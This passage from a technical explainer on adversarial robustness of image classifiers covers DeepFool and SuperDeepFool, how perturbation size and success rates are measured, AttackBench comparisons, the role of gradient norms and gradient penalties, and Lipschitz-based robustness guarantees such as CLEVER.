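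The method of Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it also seeks the smallest L2 perturbation for each picture. DeepFool improved on it mainly in speed. It ran more than 30 times faster on all four networks, and on Network in Network it took 1.1 seconds per picture instead of more than 50. DeepFool's perturbations were also 4% to 23% smaller.

### Training on DeepFool's perturbations

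Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained the four smaller networks for five more passes through the data, using only perturbed images. Training on images perturbed by DeepFool increased robustness by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network, while training on images perturbed by FGSM sometimes reduced it.

Fine-tuning on FGSM pictures also made the networks less accurate on clean images. Network in Network's test error rose from 11.5% to 21.2%, while fine-tuning on DeepFool's pictures reduced it slightly, to 11.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that FGSM training improved test error on MNIST, but they trained with a modified loss instead of fine-tuning on perturbed pictures alone.

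Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. A big enough change can turn a handwritten 1 into something that looks like a 7, and the network would then learn from a wrong label. To check this, they doubled and tripled the size of DeepFool's perturbations, keeping the directions the same, and trained networks on them. Those networks were less robust, which supports the researchers' explanation.

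They also used this kind of training to show that a weak attack can mislead an evaluator. They trained Network in Network on FGSM images with a lower learning rate and measured its robustness after each pass with both DeepFool and FGSM. FGSM exaggerated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass. DeepFool was the better measure here, but its distances are also estimates, and a network can appear more robust because DeepFool has become worse at finding the nearest boundary.

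### Why the result need not be the minimum

DeepFool is a greedy method, so it takes the best step from its current position without considering later steps. Each step is the shortest one to a linearised boundary, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the sum of the steps is not guaranteed to be the shortest perturbation from the original picture.

A curved version of the two-pixel model shows how large the error can be. Suppose the margin is 1 − x₁² − 4x₂², so the boundary is part of an ellipse, and the attack starts at (0.4, 0.1). The margin there is 0.8 and its gradient is (−0.8, −0.8). DeepFool steps by (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.6), where the margin is −1.25. The label has changed, so the attack stops with a perturbation of L2 length 0.71, although the nearest point on the boundary is 0.35 from the start.

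Most of the excess comes from overshooting the boundary. The picture crosses it after a distance of 0.38, sooner than the linear approximation implies, because the margin falls faster and faster along this path. The rest comes from the direction, since the shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at right angles and DeepFool's path crosses it about 21 degrees away from perpendicular.

DeepFool can also move toward a boundary that isn't the nearest one. Suppose a model's input is a single pixel with value 0.5, where the margin is 0.3. Lowering the pixel reduces the margin gently, until it reaches zero at 0.2. Raising the pixel increases the margin until 0.55, after which the margin drops steeply to zero at 0.6. DeepFool follows the slope at 0.5, so it lowers the pixel and needs a perturbation of 0.3, although raising the pixel by 0.1 would be enough.

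Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested real networks for the errors of length and direction. They shortened DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR10 images on a ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The share of images that fooled the network dropped sharply only when the perturbations were about 10% shorter. If the perturbations had been minimal, even a slight shortening would have restored the original label.

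To test the direction, they measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. A cosine of 1 means the two are parallel, as they should be for a minimal perturbation. The average was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but 0.14 on the ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a Wide ResNet, a larger variant. On the two larger networks, DeepFool's perturbations were closer to parallel to the boundary than perpendicular to it.

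### How SuperDeepFool corrects the direction

SuperDeepFool adds a projection to DeepFool. It first runs DeepFool until the label changes, which gives a misclassified picture x̃ near the boundary. There it computes w, the gradient of the new class's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit. It then keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

x = x₀ + [(x̃ − x₀) · w / ‖w‖₂²] · w

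Here x₀ is the original picture. The new perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary near x̃ and never longer than the old one. If the projection moves the picture back into its original class, the attack runs DeepFool again from there and repeats the projection. Otherwise it stops. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also add a final line search that shortens the perturbation until the picture is almost on the boundary.

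In the curved example, x̃ is (0.9, 0.6), and w has the direction (1.8, 4.8). The projection changes the perturbation from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.23, 0.60), which still fools the model. Its length falls only from 0.71 to 0.64, but its direction is much better. A line search along the new direction reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.349, compared with 0.383 along DeepFool's direction and a true minimum of 0.348.

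Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other ways of alternating DeepFool steps with projections. On a small CIFAR10 network, plain DeepFool found perturbations with a median L2 norm of 0.15. Adding one projection after every DeepFool step reduced this to 0.13, and adding three gave 0.14. Running DeepFool until the label changed, before each projection, gave 0.10. They speculate that several projections in a row undo some of DeepFool's progress towards the boundary. Their analysis shows that repeated projections can shrink the perturbation to zero.

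This last version is the one they compared with other attacks, including ALMA, a slower minimum-norm attack that uses general-purpose optimisation. Each entry gives the median L2 perturbation, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets:

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 0.10 (100) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 0.10 (100) |
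| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, ImageNet | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 0.85 (100) |
| Robust network, MNIST | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) | 1.26 (1,000) |

DeepFool's perturbations on the standard ResNet-50 were more than three times as large as SuperDeepFool's. On the robust MNIST network, DeepFool failed on 6.6% of the images, while SuperDeepFool and ALMA fooled the network on every image. ALMA's perturbations were slightly smaller than SuperDeepFool's on this network, but it needed about twenty times as much computation.

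The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from the table. In a separate test of the line search, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give DeepFool's value on a standard Wide ResNet for CIFAR10 as 0.19, not 0.26. The line search reduced it to 0.16, but SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without one, so the change of direction mattered more on this network. On one of the three robust networks in the same test, the line search alone took DeepFool from 1.36 to 1.13, close to SuperDeepFool's 1.09, so going too far was the larger problem there.

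DeepFool's errors can also distort comparisons between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.40 without pooling and 0.90 with it, which would mean pooling made the network more than twice as robust. SuperDeepFool's median rose only from 0.16 to 0.21, and the increases with four other attacks ranged from 21% to 56%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from DeepFool doing worse on the network with pooling.

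An L-infinity version of SuperDeepFool also found smaller perturbations than DeepFool, with medians of 0.019 versus 0.031 on one robust CIFAR10 network and 0.027 versus 0.043 on another. A targeted version fooled a standard network on 98.2% of images, and the researchers don't yet know why it failed on the rest. They prove convergence results for the DeepFool step and the projection separately, but not for alternating between them. The projection also can't correct for choosing the wrong boundary, so in the one-pixel example above, SuperDeepFool would go left just as DeepFool does.

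These comparisons come from SuperDeepFool's inventors, one of whom also co-invented DeepFool. *AttackBench* independently supports the finding that the original attack is weak, since DeepFool was among its lowest-scoring L2 and L-infinity attacks on CIFAR10. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used seven minimum-norm attacks in its evaluation but included neither DeepFool nor SuperDeepFool, so its results don't show how SuperDeepFool compares with current alternatives. One of the seven, a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, begins much as DeepFool does, by using a linear approximation to estimate the distance to the boundary. It then takes that estimate as its first perturbation budget and adjusts the budget during the run.

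## How are perturbation size and success rate measured?

A fixed-budget attack such as BIM either fools the model within ε or fails, so researchers usually report its success rate, the share of correctly classified images that it makes the model misclassify. A minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool gives a perturbation size for each image, so researchers usually report the average size. The two kinds of result are hard to compare. For example, a 67% success rate at ε = 0.5 and a median perturbation size of 0.4 could describe the same attack on the same network.

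### The curve of accuracy against epsilon

Robust accuracy, which connects perturbation size and success rate, is the share of all pictures that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker may use any perturbation up to size ε. If d is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on a given picture, robust accuracy at ε is the share of pictures with d > ε. A picture that the model gets wrong without any perturbation has d = 0.

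Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds these L2 distances for ten pictures: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 3.0. The model was already wrong about the picture with distance 0, so the success rate covers the other nine.

| ε | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 89% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 100% |

A minimum-norm attack fills in every row of this table in one run, while a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each row. In *HO-FMN*, a paper on tuning minimum-norm attacks, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) give this as their reason for preferring them.

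The true curve may be lower than the measured one because, as Mura and colleagues point out, an attack's failure on a picture doesn't prove that the picture is safe. Better attacks and more computation can therefore only lower the measured curve. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. If a fast attack puts a new network's curve below the curve that a slower attack found for an older network, the evaluator can reject the new network without running the slower attack on it.

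The choice of ε can also decide which of two networks looks better. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, on CIFAR10 networks at the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A network trained against L-infinity perturbations kept an accuracy of 71.1%, and one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together kept 58.9%. The order reverses at larger budgets, and the second network has a slightly larger area under its curve of accuracy against ε. Across the range of L2 budgets they tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

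### Mean, median and relative distance

A single typical distance is easier to report than a curve. In the example, the nine originally correct pictures have a median distance of 0.4 and a mean of 0.71. The mean is higher because the picture at 3.0 contributes almost half of the total distance. Mura and colleagues use the median because outliers affect it less and it is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the pictures.

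The area under the robust-accuracy curve equals the mean distance over all the pictures, if pictures the model already misclassified count as zero. In the example, both are 0.64.

The DeepFool paper measures the relative distance ‖r‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ for a perturbation r of an image x. This ratio is the same whether pixels range from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, because the change of scale multiplies both norms by 255. It also makes small and large images easier to compare. For example, copying every pixel into a two-by-two block doubles both norms and does not change the ratio.

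However, the ratio depends on how bright the image is. In a 784-pixel image, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.28 has a relative size of 2% if every pixel is 0.5, but 10% if every pixel is 0.1. DeepFool's average ratios of 0.20 for LeNet on MNIST and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet on ImageNet therefore reflect differences between the images as well as between the networks.

### Pixel scales and norms

Absolute distances depend on the pixel scale, and confusing scales can ruin an experiment. With pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of ε = 8 imposes no limit. With pixels between 0 and 255, a budget of ε = 8/255 allows changes of only about 0.03 of a grey level, which saving the picture as an ordinary image file rounds away.

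Converting between norms is less exact than converting between scales. For a perturbation δ of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The L2 and L-infinity norms are equal when only one value changes. The L2 norm reaches √n times the L-infinity norm when all n values change by the same amount, as with FGSM. Colour images have three values per pixel, so a 32 by 32 CIFAR10 image has n = 3,072 and √n ≈ 55.

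The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR10, 8/255, therefore permits an L2 norm of up to 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half the pixel range, which the L-infinity budget forbids. If the attacker spreads the same L2 budget evenly across all values, each changes by only 2.3 grey levels. Each budget permits some perturbations that the other forbids, and multiplying the L-infinity budget by √n gives only an upper limit on the L2 norm.

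The root-mean-square size that Szegedy and colleagues reported is the L2 norm divided by √n. Their average of 0.065 per pixel on MNIST corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.8, a much larger number for the same amount of distortion.

A network's robustness in one norm doesn't reliably predict its robustness in another. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR10 networks by the area under their curves, the top network against L-infinity perturbations came 16th against L2 perturbations.

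### Failed attacks and iteration limits

A mean distance also depends on how the evaluator handles failures. Suppose the attack in the example fails on the most resistant picture, instead of finding the perturbation of size 3.0. Leaving this picture out lowers the mean from 0.71 to 0.43, so the attack appears better even though it did worse. Some programs return the original picture after a failure. If the evaluator records that as a distance of zero, the mean drops to 0.38. Recording the failure as an infinite distance makes the mean infinite but leaves the median at 0.4. The median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the pictures.

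An experiment by Vigouroux and Picard (2018), in *FUNN*, shows how misleading a mean over successes can be. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, to resist perturbations produced by a second autoencoder. Then they trained a classifier for MNIST digits on the compressed pictures and attacked it with Foolbox's version of DeepFool, using different limits on the number of iterations:

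| Iteration limit | L2 DeepFool success | Mean L2 norm of successes | L-infinity DeepFool success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54% | 0.0075 | 4.13% |
| 200 | 1.35% | – | 89.20% |
| 1,000 | 15.25% | 0.73 | – |

With 50 iterations, L2 DeepFool fooled a classifier built on an ordinary autoencoder 94.41% of the time, with a mean perturbation of 1.25. It fooled the hardened network only 0.54% of the time, with a mean of 0.0075. The second mean is over 160 times smaller, but it doesn't show that the hardened network is easier to fool, because it covers only the digits on which the attack succeeded, presumably the ones nearest the boundary. When Vigouroux and Picard allowed 1,000 iterations, the attack succeeded on more difficult digits and the hardened network's mean rose almost a hundredfold.

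The low success rates at 50 iterations were also misleading, because they were at least partly a failure of the attack. With four times as many iterations, the L-infinity success rate rose from 4% to 89%, and Vigouroux and Picard concluded that the network was not robust to the longer attack. They add that the network may still have some robustness, since even the successes at 50 iterations needed large perturbations, with a mean L2 norm of 1.13. They recommend testing DeepFool with several iteration limits, which they say researchers rarely do. They were also surprised that a much cruder attack, which sets randomly chosen pixels to their minimum or maximum value, succeeded on 4.72% of digits, more than L2 DeepFool did in 50 iterations.

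DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations in its inventors' tests, so a limit of 50 is generous for many networks. An evaluator can check whether 50 is enough by raising the limit and seeing if the success rate changes.

### AttackBench's query limit and optimality score

Iterations are a poor unit for comparing different attacks, because one attack may compute a single gradient per iteration while another computes one for every class. *AttackBench* instead limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the network per picture, counting both forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute gradients. An attack that uses one of each per step can take 1,000 steps.

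The benchmark puts a wrapper around the network that counts the passes and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. Keeping the smallest is necessary because some attack programs return their last perturbation even when an earlier one was smaller. After 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no more progress.

Comparing fixed-budget attacks by distance requires an extra search over the budget ε. *AttackBench* starts with ε = 1 for L2 or 1/255 for L-infinity, then doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one budget that fails and one that works, it repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. The search runs the attack ten times per picture, and all ten runs share the 2,000 passes.

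To score an attack, *AttackBench* compares its curve with the best curve that all the attacks achieve together, using the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each picture. The score, called optimality, is

optimality = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

Here A is the area under the attack's curve and A* is the area under the best curve, both measured up to ε₀, the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds, which equals the accuracy on unmodified images multiplied by ε₀. An attack that never succeeds scores 0%, and one that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 100%.

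If the ten distances in the earlier example are the best known, then ε₀ is 3.0, A₀ is 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 and A* is 0.64. An attack that needs twice the distance on every picture has an area of 0.98 up to ε₀, so its optimality is (2.7 − 0.98)/(2.7 − 0.64), or 83%. An optimality of 83% here therefore means that perturbations are twice the best known size, not 17% too large. One unusual picture can also change the score a lot. If the most resistant picture had a distance of 1.2 instead of 3.0, the same attack would score only 61%.

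### DDN and FMN

The best L2 attack in *AttackBench* on both CIFAR10 and ImageNet was Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), a minimum-norm attack. Like the L2-normalised gradient attack, DDN uses the gradient to set the direction of its step but not the length. Nearly all the top attacks in the benchmark do this in some form.

The Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack, which Mura and colleagues describe in detail, keeps a current budget ε for each picture. If the model misclassifies the current picture, FMN reduces ε by a small percentage, and otherwise it increases ε. It then computes the gradient of the margin, divides it by its L2 norm and takes a step that lowers the margin. Finally, it projects the perturbation back to size ε if it is too large, and clips the pixels to their permitted range. The changes to ε start at 5% and shrink during the run, and the step size also shrinks.

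DeepFool stops when the label first changes, but FMN keeps moving back and forth across the boundary and returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found. The extra computation gives FMN many chances to improve on a poor first crossing.

### How implementations of the same attack differ

*AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, with their default settings. Three were L2 versions of DeepFool: the original, Foolbox's and ART's. The table gives their results on two CIFAR10 networks, with Foolbox's DDN for comparison. One network has no defence, and the other has a certified defence, which is training that makes it possible to prove that small perturbations can't change some of the network's answers.

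| Implementation | Success, certified | Optimality, certified | Success, undefended | Optimality, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, original | 83.9% | 58.0% | 96.3% | 67.2% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 92.8% | 57.6% | 100% | 67.2% |
| DeepFool, ART | 78.8% | 44.9% | 78.1% | 47.9% |
| DDN, Foolbox | 100% | 88.7% | 100% | 98.0% |

These success rates count perturbations of any size. Some perturbation therefore always works, since the attacker could turn the picture into one from another class. When the original DeepFool misses 16% of the inputs on the certified network, it has failed to find perturbations that exist, so the misses are no evidence that the network is robust.

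The success rates also count inputs that the network misclassified before any attack. On the certified network, one broken attack in the same comparison had a 61% success rate despite making a single forward pass and computing no gradients, so about 61% of the inputs must have been misclassified from the start. Among the remaining 39%, the original DeepFool succeeded on about 59%, Foolbox's version on 82% and ART's on 46%. Excluding the misclassified inputs widens the gap between Foolbox and ART from 14 points to 36.

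*AttackBench* gives the same broken attack an optimality score of 59.6% on the certified network, higher than any version of DeepFool. By the published formula it should score zero, because it never changed a label. The actual calculation may handle failures differently, so the scores are safest to compare between attacks that succeed on every input. Foolbox's DeepFool and DDN both did so on the undefended network. DDN scored 31 points higher there, which is good evidence that it finds smaller perturbations.

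DDN also used far more computation, making 2,000 passes per picture on the undefended network, compared with 161 for Foolbox's DeepFool and 28 for the original. ART's version of DeepFool used all 2,000 passes but did worst. It made about five backward passes for each forward pass. *AttackBench* doesn't explain why it failed so often.

A success rate measured without a limit on perturbation size can be almost meaningless. On a CIFAR10 network whose defence obscures its gradients, Foolbox's DeepFool fooled the model on every input, but its optimality was 0.9%, and nearly all its perturbations were far larger than necessary.

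The 2025 conference version of *AttackBench* reports averages over all five CIFAR10 networks, which obscure such extremes. Foolbox's L2 DeepFool averages 98.6% success and 40.6% optimality, compared with 100% and 92.9% for DDN. Under the L-infinity norm, Foolbox's BIM averages 94.6% optimality and its DeepFool 46.8%. BIM finds much smaller perturbations than DeepFool when it can search for its budget, though it uses nearly eight times as many passes.

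*AttackBench* traced some other differences to the code. ART's Auto-PGD makes five random starts by default, while the original makes one. The extra starts use up the passes before the search reaches small budgets, and the average L1 optimality on CIFAR10 falls from 91% to 26%. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% under the L2 norm, while the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9%. The original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used a loss based on differences between logits. This may explain the gap, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Torchattacks' DeepFool could crash while processing a batch, depending on the labels.

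Scionis and colleagues included DDN and FMN in their 2026 comparison, but looked for the best combination of attacks within a limited number of passes. They built each combination step by step, each time adding the passes that gave the largest reduction in the area under the curve per pass. The resulting L2 combination consisted of ALMA, a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, and PDGD. Even a strong attack adds little if the others already find equally small perturbations, so DDN's absence doesn't show that it is weak. With 12,000 passes per picture, the L2 combination did at least as well as AutoAttack at the usual budgets on all 13 networks held out for testing, while the L-infinity combination, which included FMN, did so on only five.

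## Why does a larger gradient let a smaller perturbation succeed?

A perturbation fools a model by pushing the margin below zero. The size it needs to be depends on the margin and on how quickly the margin falls as the pixels change. The margin's gradient measures that rate, so if two pictures have the same margin, the one with the larger gradient usually needs the smaller perturbation.

### How much a perturbation can raise the loss

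An FGSM step of size ε raises a linear loss by ε times the gradient's L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its components. The best L2 attack of size ε moves along the gradient and raises the loss by ε times the gradient's L2 norm.

The general rule, which Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive, is that the best attack of size ε in the Lp norm raises the loss by about

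ε · ‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Mathematicians call the Lq norm the dual of the Lp norm. The dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

In the two-pixel model, the loss gradient at (0.9, 0.4) is (−0.36, 0.12), which has an L1 norm of 0.48 and an L2 norm of 0.38. With ε = 0.1, the rule predicts that the loss rises by 0.048 under the L-infinity attack and 0.038 under the L2 attack. The actual increases are larger, at 0.057 and 0.043, because the loss gets steeper as the model becomes less confident. The error grows with ε. At ε = 0.5, where the L-infinity attack reaches the boundary, the rule predicts a loss of 0.37, but the actual loss is 0.69.

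### The distance to the boundary

The margin is a better guide to the boundary, because it comes straight from the logits, before softmax and the logarithm bend the curve. DeepFool's L2 and L-infinity steps are two cases of one formula. A perturbation of size d can lower the margin by about d times the dual norm of the margin's gradient, so the margin reaches zero at a distance of about

d ≈ m(x) / ‖∇ₓm(x)‖_q

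In the two-pixel model, the formula gives distances of 0.5 in the L-infinity norm and 0.63 in the L2 norm. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) shows that the formula is exact for linear classifiers in every Lp norm.

Two variants of the model show when a larger gradient matters. All three rows describe the picture (0.9, 0.4), and both gradient norms are L1 norms:

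| Model | Margin | Norm of margin gradient | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | Norm of loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Steeper: 6x₁ − 2x₂ − 2.6 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Logits doubled: 6x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

The size of the gradient matters only relative to the margin. The steeper model and the original are equally confident about this picture, but the steeper model's margin falls twice as fast, so half the perturbation is enough. Doubling the logits doubles both the margin and the slopes, so the distance to the decision boundary stays the same, as DeepFool's step did.

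The loss gradient can be a misleading measure of vulnerability, since doubling the logits reduces it by 70% without making the picture any harder to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly note that multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant leaves its decisions unchanged but alters the cross-entropy loss, and therefore how much an attack increases that loss.

A large loss gradient still reliably indicates that the boundary is close. In a linear model with two classes, the norm of the loss gradient is (1 − p) times the norm of the gradient of the margin m, where p is the probability of the true class. Multiplying the loss gradient's norm by the distance to the boundary gives m(1 − p), which is never more than 0.28 for a correctly classified picture. The distance is therefore at most 0.28 divided by the norm of the loss gradient. If that norm is 10, the boundary is at most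 0.028 away. If it is 0.001, the upper limit is 280, which is too loose to be useful for pixels between 0 and 1.

### Training networks to have different gradients

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) came across the effect of gradient magnitude while working on a defence in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. They had trained dozens of networks, and attack success rates varied greatly even between networks with almost the same training settings. They suspected the cause was the size of the input-output Jacobian for the true class, which is the gradient of that class's output with respect to the pixels.

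To test this, Adam and colleagues trained small LeNet networks on MNIST with an extra term that pushed the L2 norm of this gradient towards a chosen target. They trained eight networks per target, each with a different random seed, and attacked them with the iterative sign-gradient attack at ε = 0.3. The success rate clearly rose with the gradient norm. They recommend measuring this norm before attributing a difference in robustness to the training settings.

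The sign attack takes steps of the same size whether the gradient is large or small, so shorter steps can't explain the lower success rates. But the experiment doesn't show that the boundary moved further away. A follow-up, *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019), takes the output to be a probability, not a logit. If the 2018 experiment did too, a network could have reached a low target just by becoming more confident. In the two-pixel model, doubling the logits reduces the L2 norm of the probability's gradient from 0.33 to 0.11 without moving the boundary. Measuring the distance to the boundary, or the margin along with its gradient, would have distinguished the two explanations.

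The 2018 success rates are also hard to compare with other results. In another experiment from the same paper, FGSM fooled an undefended LeNet on only 17.6% of the digits, while the maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 89.4% at the slightly smaller budget of 0.25. The upward trend is therefore more informative than the success rate at any one gradient norm.

The follow-up also derives how far one step lowers the true class's probability f. A sign step of size ε lowers it by about ε‖∇ₓf‖₁, which matches the dual-norm rule. A raw gradient step lowers it by about ε‖∇ₓf‖₂². The norm is squared because a larger gradient both lengthens the raw step and makes the probability fall faster, so doubling the gradient quadruples the effect. Adam and colleagues warn that a small gradient can give a false sense of security against simple attacks, and they ask researchers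 to report the gradient's L2 norm alongside their success rates.

### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

If large gradients make networks vulnerable, then training a network to have small ones should make it more robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that a common defence already does this approximately. Suppose training gives equal weight to each original picture and an adversarial version of it. The dual-norm rule turns the combined loss into a gradient penalty:

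½L(x) + ½L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖_q

For small ε, training on FGSM examples is therefore nearly the same as adding a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. Training on L2 examples corresponds to a penalty on the L2 norm, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 with convolutional networks of the same architecture. They trained some with gradient penalties and others on one-step or PGD adversarial examples, varying the strength of each method. They then attacked every network with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.5% of its range. When vulnerability was plotted against average loss-gradient norm, the networks fell close to a single curve, regardless of training method. Gradient penalties and adversarial training also gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability.

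The choice of norm made little difference. Across the networks, the average L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were almost proportional, so penalizing one also reduced the other. This could explain why training against one kind of attack also protected the networks against the other.

This is good evidence that gradients account for much of the vulnerability to small perturbations. But the budget was only about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and the linear approximation works best for small changes. The curve also relates averages over many pictures, so it doesn't show how well the gradient predicts which individual pictures are vulnerable. The gradients have to be measured on test pictures, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training continued, gradient norms fell on the training pictures and rose on the test pictures.

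Hein and Andriushchenko had earlier proposed the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which is closer to the distance formula. It penalises differences between the gradients of the logits, and so the slopes of the margins, while the ordinary loss encourages large margins. On a residual network for CIFAR10, the perturbations needed to fool the network were two to three times larger with this penalty than with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting. The penalty also slightly reduced accuracy. But when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues included it in their comparison, its trade-off between accuracy and robustness at high strengths was worse than that of the penalties on the loss gradient, possibly because it penalises every pair of classes equally, including pairs that don't matter for a given picture.

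### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Earlier attempts to use gradient penalties on ImageNet had not matched adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came close using a Swin Transformer, a newer kind of image classifier. They added a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient and trained only on unperturbed images. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack with three L-infinity budgets:

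| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch as adversarial training. Its disadvantage grew with ε, from 0.4 points to 4.5, as expected of a method that controls the slope only at the original picture. The comparison at the two smaller values of ε may make the penalty look better than it is, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran adversarial training only with ε = 4/255, and training with a smaller ε might have done better there. AutoAttack includes a black-box attack as well as gradient-based ones, so the penalty probably didn't just hide the gradients from the attacker.

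The penalty's success depended on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function applied after each layer. Many older networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the penalty to train a ResNet-50 with ReLU, its clean accuracy fell sharply and its robustness barely improved. When they replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, the network's clean and robust accuracy nearly matched those of a network trained on adversarial examples. Reducing a gradient through training requires information about how the gradient itself would change, and a slope that is constant except for sudden jumps probably provides too little.

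They also measured the loss gradients of existing networks. The average L1 norm was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin Transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. For the adversarially trained network, the average was 76 on images where a 10-step PGD attack succeeded and 11 on images where it failed.

A small loss gradient doesn't guarantee robustness, as an ordinary ResNet-50 shows. PGD failed on only 0.25% of the images, and their gradients had an average L1 norm of 0.03, compared with 3,021 for the rest. But AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%, so those images were vulnerable too. PGD probably missed them because of saturation.

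### From one gradient to a guarantee

Even the margin's gradient gives the slope only at the picture, and the slope can change on the way to the boundary. In the curved two-pixel example used for DeepFool, where the picture has a margin of 0.8, the formula gives an L2 distance of 0.71, about twice the true distance of 0.35.

Hein and Andriushchenko turn the formula into a guarantee by using the steepest slope in a whole neighbourhood. Consider every input within a distance R of the picture, and let K be the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient among them. K is a local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance within that region. Moving a distance d can't lower the margin by more than Kd, so the label can't change within a distance of

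min(m(x) / K, R)

A larger R extends the region but may include steeper places, so the evaluator chooses the R that gives the best guarantee. In the curved example, this is R = 0.26, where K is about 3.0 and m/K is also 0.26. No attack can succeed with a perturbation smaller than this. The guarantee is cautious, since the true distance is 0.35, but it doesn't overstate that distance as the estimate of 0.71 does.

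K is hard to calculate. Hein and Andriushchenko derived limits on it for kernel methods, an older type of classifier, and for neural networks with one hidden layer, but the computation grows rapidly with more layers. A global Lipschitz constant, which covers every possible input, is easier to calculate but gives guarantees up to eight times smaller. This is because it applies the steepest slope everywhere, while a good classifier may be almost flat around most pictures and steep only where one class changes into another.

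### CLEVER and Goodfellow's counterexample

For large networks, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate K by sampling. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the picture, compute the norm of the margin's gradient at every point, and keep the largest value from each batch. They then fit these 500 values with a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, and take the curve's upper end as the estimate of K. Their score, CLEVER, is the margin divided by this estimate, up to a maximum of R.

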